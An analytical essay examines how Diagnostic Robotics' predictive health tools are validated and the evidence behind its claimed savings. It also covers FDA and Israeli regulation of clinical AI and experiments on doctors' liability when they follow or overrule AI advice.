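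Radinsky told Haaretz in 2022 that algorithms for preventing bias were already benefiting 30 million patients in the American health plans that work with her company. In its post from the same year, the company describes "systematic QA" (quality assurance), representative data and continuous monitoring, and says staff take time to make sure they are not using data that reflect existing bias. Avoiding such data would be very difficult, since Radinsky's own research suggests that this bias is widespread in medical data. Neither the interview nor the post identifies the algorithms or gives separate results for women and men.

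## How should predictive tools be checked, and who answers for their errors?

Radinsky gave her fullest account of how to check medical AI in a January 2024 interview with FMAI Hub, *How AI is shaping the future of value-based care*. Asked what she most wanted Diagnostic Robotics to achieve within five years, she said she hoped for tools that beat people at specific diagnostic tasks, which would take "validation against real-world outcomes". She also wanted the tools to keep learning from new data, be transparent about how they reach decisions, and protect patients' privacy. She did not say how accurate a tool must be or who should test it.

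Validation means testing a model on patients whose records its developers did not use to build it. It covers both whether the predictions come true and whether anyone is better off. A model could predict every hospital stay correctly and still help nobody if nurses could not prevent any of them. Models can also predict poorly. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for nearly one in five of all admitted patients.

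Radinsky wants models to keep learning because medicine changes. The Israel Medical Association similarly says, in a position paper described by The Jerusalem Post, that a system that works well at launch may not work well a year later, when the patients or treatment protocols are different. But retraining on new data can also make an accurate model worse. Suppose a model flags a woman as likely to need a hospital, a nurse phones her, and she stays well. Her record now shows no admission, which counts as evidence that patients like her are safe, so a model retrained on that record may stop flagging them.

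On transparency, Diagnostic Robotics' marketing gives an idea of what a user might see. Its *Stop CHF cost escalation* describes a 78-year-old woman whom the model picked out after she made an emergency visit for a urinary infection, her kidney disease worsened and she suddenly stopped taking her diabetes medicine. A nurse can check those facts and act on them, but can't learn from them how often the model is wrong about such patients.

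Radinsky's demands for validation and for continuous learning are hard to meet together. If a company tests a model in January and retrains it in June, the January results describe a model that is no longer in use. Since December 2022, American law has let companies manage this by including a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The plan sets out the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A plan might allow a company to retrain a triage model every three months, as long as the new version still catches 95% of the heart attacks in a fixed set of test cases.

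This is a sensible compromise, but it covers only changes the company can foresee and only software the FDA regulates. Passing such a test also would not show that patients still benefit.

### The $1,600 saving

In the same interview, Radinsky said that her company's work with Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers had demonstrated savings of "$1600 per member per month". She mentioned 40 million members in the same sentence. Saving that much for all of them would total $768 billion a year, so the figure must apply to a much smaller group.

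The $1,600 figure comes from an analysis that Diagnostic Robotics carried out with Blue Cross Blue Shield of Rhode Island, covering members with chronic heart failure. It is the reduction in the monthly cost of care for "engaged" members, presumably those who responded when the insurer contacted them. Elsewhere the company attributes the same figure to "a national health plan", although the Rhode Island insurer serves one small state. It also says that 33% of the patients its software identified became engaged. A promotional page, Risk & Insurance's *Improve the Quality of Care and Reduce Costs for Chronic Condition Management*, advertises savings of more than $19,000 a year, which is almost certainly the same result multiplied by 12.

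A manager at the insurer called the results "very promising", but the company's public summary does not give the number of patients, the period covered or the costs of similar patients whom nobody contacted. The last omission is serious because patients' costs tend to fall after a peak even if nobody intervenes.

In an invented example, an insurer has 240 patients who each cost $500 in an ordinary month. Each also has about one hospital stay a year, at an unpredictable time, that adds $12,000, so the average cost per patient is $1,500 a month. In March the insurer looks for expensive patients and finds the 20 who are in hospital. A nurse phones ten of them.

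| Invented patients | Cost in March | Average monthly cost afterwards | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whom the nurse phones | $12,500 | $1,400 | $11,100 |
| Ten whom nobody phones | $12,500 | $1,500 | $11,000 |

Without the second row, the insurer would credit the nurse with saving $11,100 per patient per month. The calls saved $100, and costs would have fallen by the other $11,000 without them. This effect is called regression to the mean, and *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial, warns that it has been a problem in earlier studies of people who use a lot of care.

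Diagnostic Robotics has a partial answer. It says its software looks for members who are likely to get worse, rather than those who are already expensive. It also reports savings four times as large as for members on the insurer's "transition of care" list, which normally means people who have just left hospital. Their costs should fall anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the savings for that list and make the company's result more impressive. But the summary leaves out how the company measured savings, and the software may also pick people whose costs are near a peak, like the woman with the recent emergency visit. Comparing two groups that both received help also cannot show what would have happened without it.

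Counting only engaged members can also mislead, because people who answer the phone and keep appointments may be healthier or better organised than those who don't. For example, researchers in Camden, New Jersey, randomly assigned 800 patients with repeated hospital admissions to intensive help after discharge or to ordinary care. *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* summarises the trial as finding no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found fewer readmissions among patients who took part more fully. They think the original analysis missed a real benefit. They may be right, but some of them work for the organisation that ran the programme, and patients who were already recovering may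 have found it easier to take part.

*On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022), a study of another insurer's heart-failure programme, gives a better idea of what to expect. It compared 1,592 members whom an algorithm had selected for nurses' calls with 1,592 similar members who got the same calls through the insurer's usual process. Over the following year, the group selected by the algorithm spent $1,517 less on outpatient care. Their total spending was $965 lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

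These patients cost about $27,300 each in that year, and saving $1,600 a month would have cut that by 70%. The gap is very large, though the Rhode Island patients may have been much more expensive. The company was also measuring something different, since the 2022 study compared two ways of choosing whom to call.

In *Effectiveness of Telephone-Based Health Coaching for Patients with Chronic Conditions*, a randomised trial, heart-failure patients coached by phone had about 0.4 fewer hospital admissions each than those who were not, although they were readmitted just as soon. Diagnostic Robotics therefore plausibly saves insurers some money, but nobody should rely on the $1,600 figure until it has been checked against a proper comparison group.

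### The missing triage results

In October 2020, the company sent a triage system for "assessment and validation" to a digital health centre run by Brown University and Lifespan, a Rhode Island hospital group (NoCamels, 2020). Radinsky had said the year before that clinical trials were under way. The software suggested diagnoses and scored each patient's risk of needing to stay in hospital. Megan Ranney, the centre's director, praised the company's "highly accurate predictive analytics" in the announcement, before the validation had taken place. Neither partner appears to have published a validation result.

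Such a test is feasible. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises one from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Researchers there trained a model on 1.8 million past emergency visits, then compared its predictions with those of triage nurses on 46,912 new visits at six departments. The model correctly predicted whether the patient would be admitted in 85.4% of cases, and the nurses in 81.6%. Of the patients who were admitted, the model identified 70.8% and the nurses 64.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not help, although some companies promise better results from people and AI together.

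Other companies besides Diagnostic Robotics also have little published evidence. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of research from 2020 to 2025, covers only six studies, none from Israel or the United States.

### What regulators require

Searches in Hebrew and English found no statement by Radinsky on the FDA, the Israeli health ministry, doctors' duties or legal liability. She does call for validation against real-world outcomes, a stricter standard than the FDA usually asks for.

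Researchers writing in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026 examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to 2 Minute Medicine. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) explains that a company can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nobody tested whether the older device helped patients, the new one can reach hospitals without that test too.

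Much clinical software does not need clearance in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support that meets four conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* sets out the first three in detail: the software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices, it must work with medical information such as patients' records and treatment guidelines, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The fourth is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. Radinsky's demand for transparency is close to this fourth condition.

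Judging from their descriptions, her company's products would probably fare differently under this law. A tool that gives advice directly to patients does not meet the third condition. The Predictive Engine, which selects people for insurers to contact, may not need the decision-support exemption, because a separate clause exempts administrative software and mentions analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. If that clause applies, the FDA will not check the engine, so the insurers that buy it will have to check it themselves.

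On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (Lazarus, 2026) explains that the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) responds that researchers must now keep up with what hospitals are installing. The case for lighter rules is reasonable for a program that reminds a doctor about an overdue blood test, but weaker for one that decides which patients a nurse is alerted to.

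*Bridging the gap*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Corso, Kim and colleagues, including the MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay, argues that health systems keep using some decision-support software they know falls under FDA oversight because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. It proposes that the public be able to see which decision-support software is in use, that industry and the FDA hold structured discussions, and that the FDA update its guidance. Disclosure would be the most useful of these for patients, who may not know that such software played a part in their care, though it would not show whether the software works.

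Israel is at an earlier stage. Liron Zohar, deputy head of the health ministry's technology division, told the Knesset health committee in January 2025 that writing rules for AI was like sailing a ship while building it. The ministry had drawn up a new regulatory track for digital medical devices and was taking public comments until April. It was also working on rules that would separate three stages of research: training a model, testing it in real conditions without affecting patients, and using it in clinical decisions. This is a sound way to check a predictive model because the second stage can reveal errors before they do harm.

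When the session's chairman, Ron Katz, asked whether the ministry set measurable targets for the AI systems it helped hospitals install, Zohar said it did not. She added that, as far as she knew, it did not recommend a system that had worked in one hospital to the others. Without targets, the ministry will find it hard to tell which systems have worked. Another committee member, Yonatan Mishraki, was more concerned that regulation might hold the field back.

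In a January 2023 letter published by the Israel Democracy Institute, critics complained that the ministry's draft AI principles were a direct translation of a 2021 American document and had not been adapted to Israel. By the time of the Knesset session, the ministry had helped an international forum of regulators produce ten principles for medical machine learning. The medical association's later position paper is more practical. It asks hospitals and health funds to look for approval even when a system does not legally count as a medical device, plan for possible failures, set up a way to report incidents, and teach staff how to document a decision that goes against the software.

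### The doctor who disagrees

In Radinsky's description, software prepares a case and a clinician decides. This implies that the clinician answers for the decision, although she has not said so. The medical association explicitly says that the doctor decides and bears the professional responsibility. It also acknowledges that Israeli law has not settled who is liable when a doctor follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

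Following the software may be safer for the doctor than overruling it. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes an experiment in which researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
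|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors were told how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when an AI had caught it. They were slightly more lenient when the AI had missed it too, and more lenient still when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Published error rates can therefore protect doctors as well as inform buyers, which is another reason for companies to release their test results.

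Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026) describes a follow-up with 282 people in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always rejected its warning. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if they read the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53% if they had also read it beforehand. Reading every scan twice, though, would take up some of the time that Radinsky wants AI to save doctors. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the software, and that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

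Researchers have found something similar for treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an American experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added Germans, including 248 doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

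| Advice and response | Dose she received | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper gives the German doctors' highest score as 60.07, clearly a misprint for 6.07. In the two middle rows, which are the most revealing, the patient received a non-standard dose and came to harm, yet Americans and German doctors judged the physician more kindly if the AI had recommended that dose. German laypeople judged the physician almost the same either way. The German doctors' views may be the better guide to Israel, which has no juries. But the differences are under one point on a seven-point scale, and a real court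 would hear far more detail than a short story gives.

In all these experiments, a doctor sees a recommendation and responds to it. That fits the company's early hospital software better than its current products. If the Predictive Engine fails to select a man whose heart failure is getting worse, no nurse hears about him, so none can correct the error. If Maxine, the voice agent, fails to flag a worrying call, the call never reaches the person who was supposed to decide what to do. Holding the clinician solely responsible makes little sense in such cases. The insurer chose the software and how many people to contact, and the company built the model and knows, or should know, how often it misses someone.

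American states are starting to deal with a related problem, insurers' use of AI to decide what to pay for. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes state bills that would restrict AI in these decisions or require a person to review each refusal. Diagnostic Robotics markets its software to the insurance staff who do such reviews. A reviewer who has only a few minutes for each case and already sees a recommendation on the screen may be no freer to disagree with it than the radiologist.
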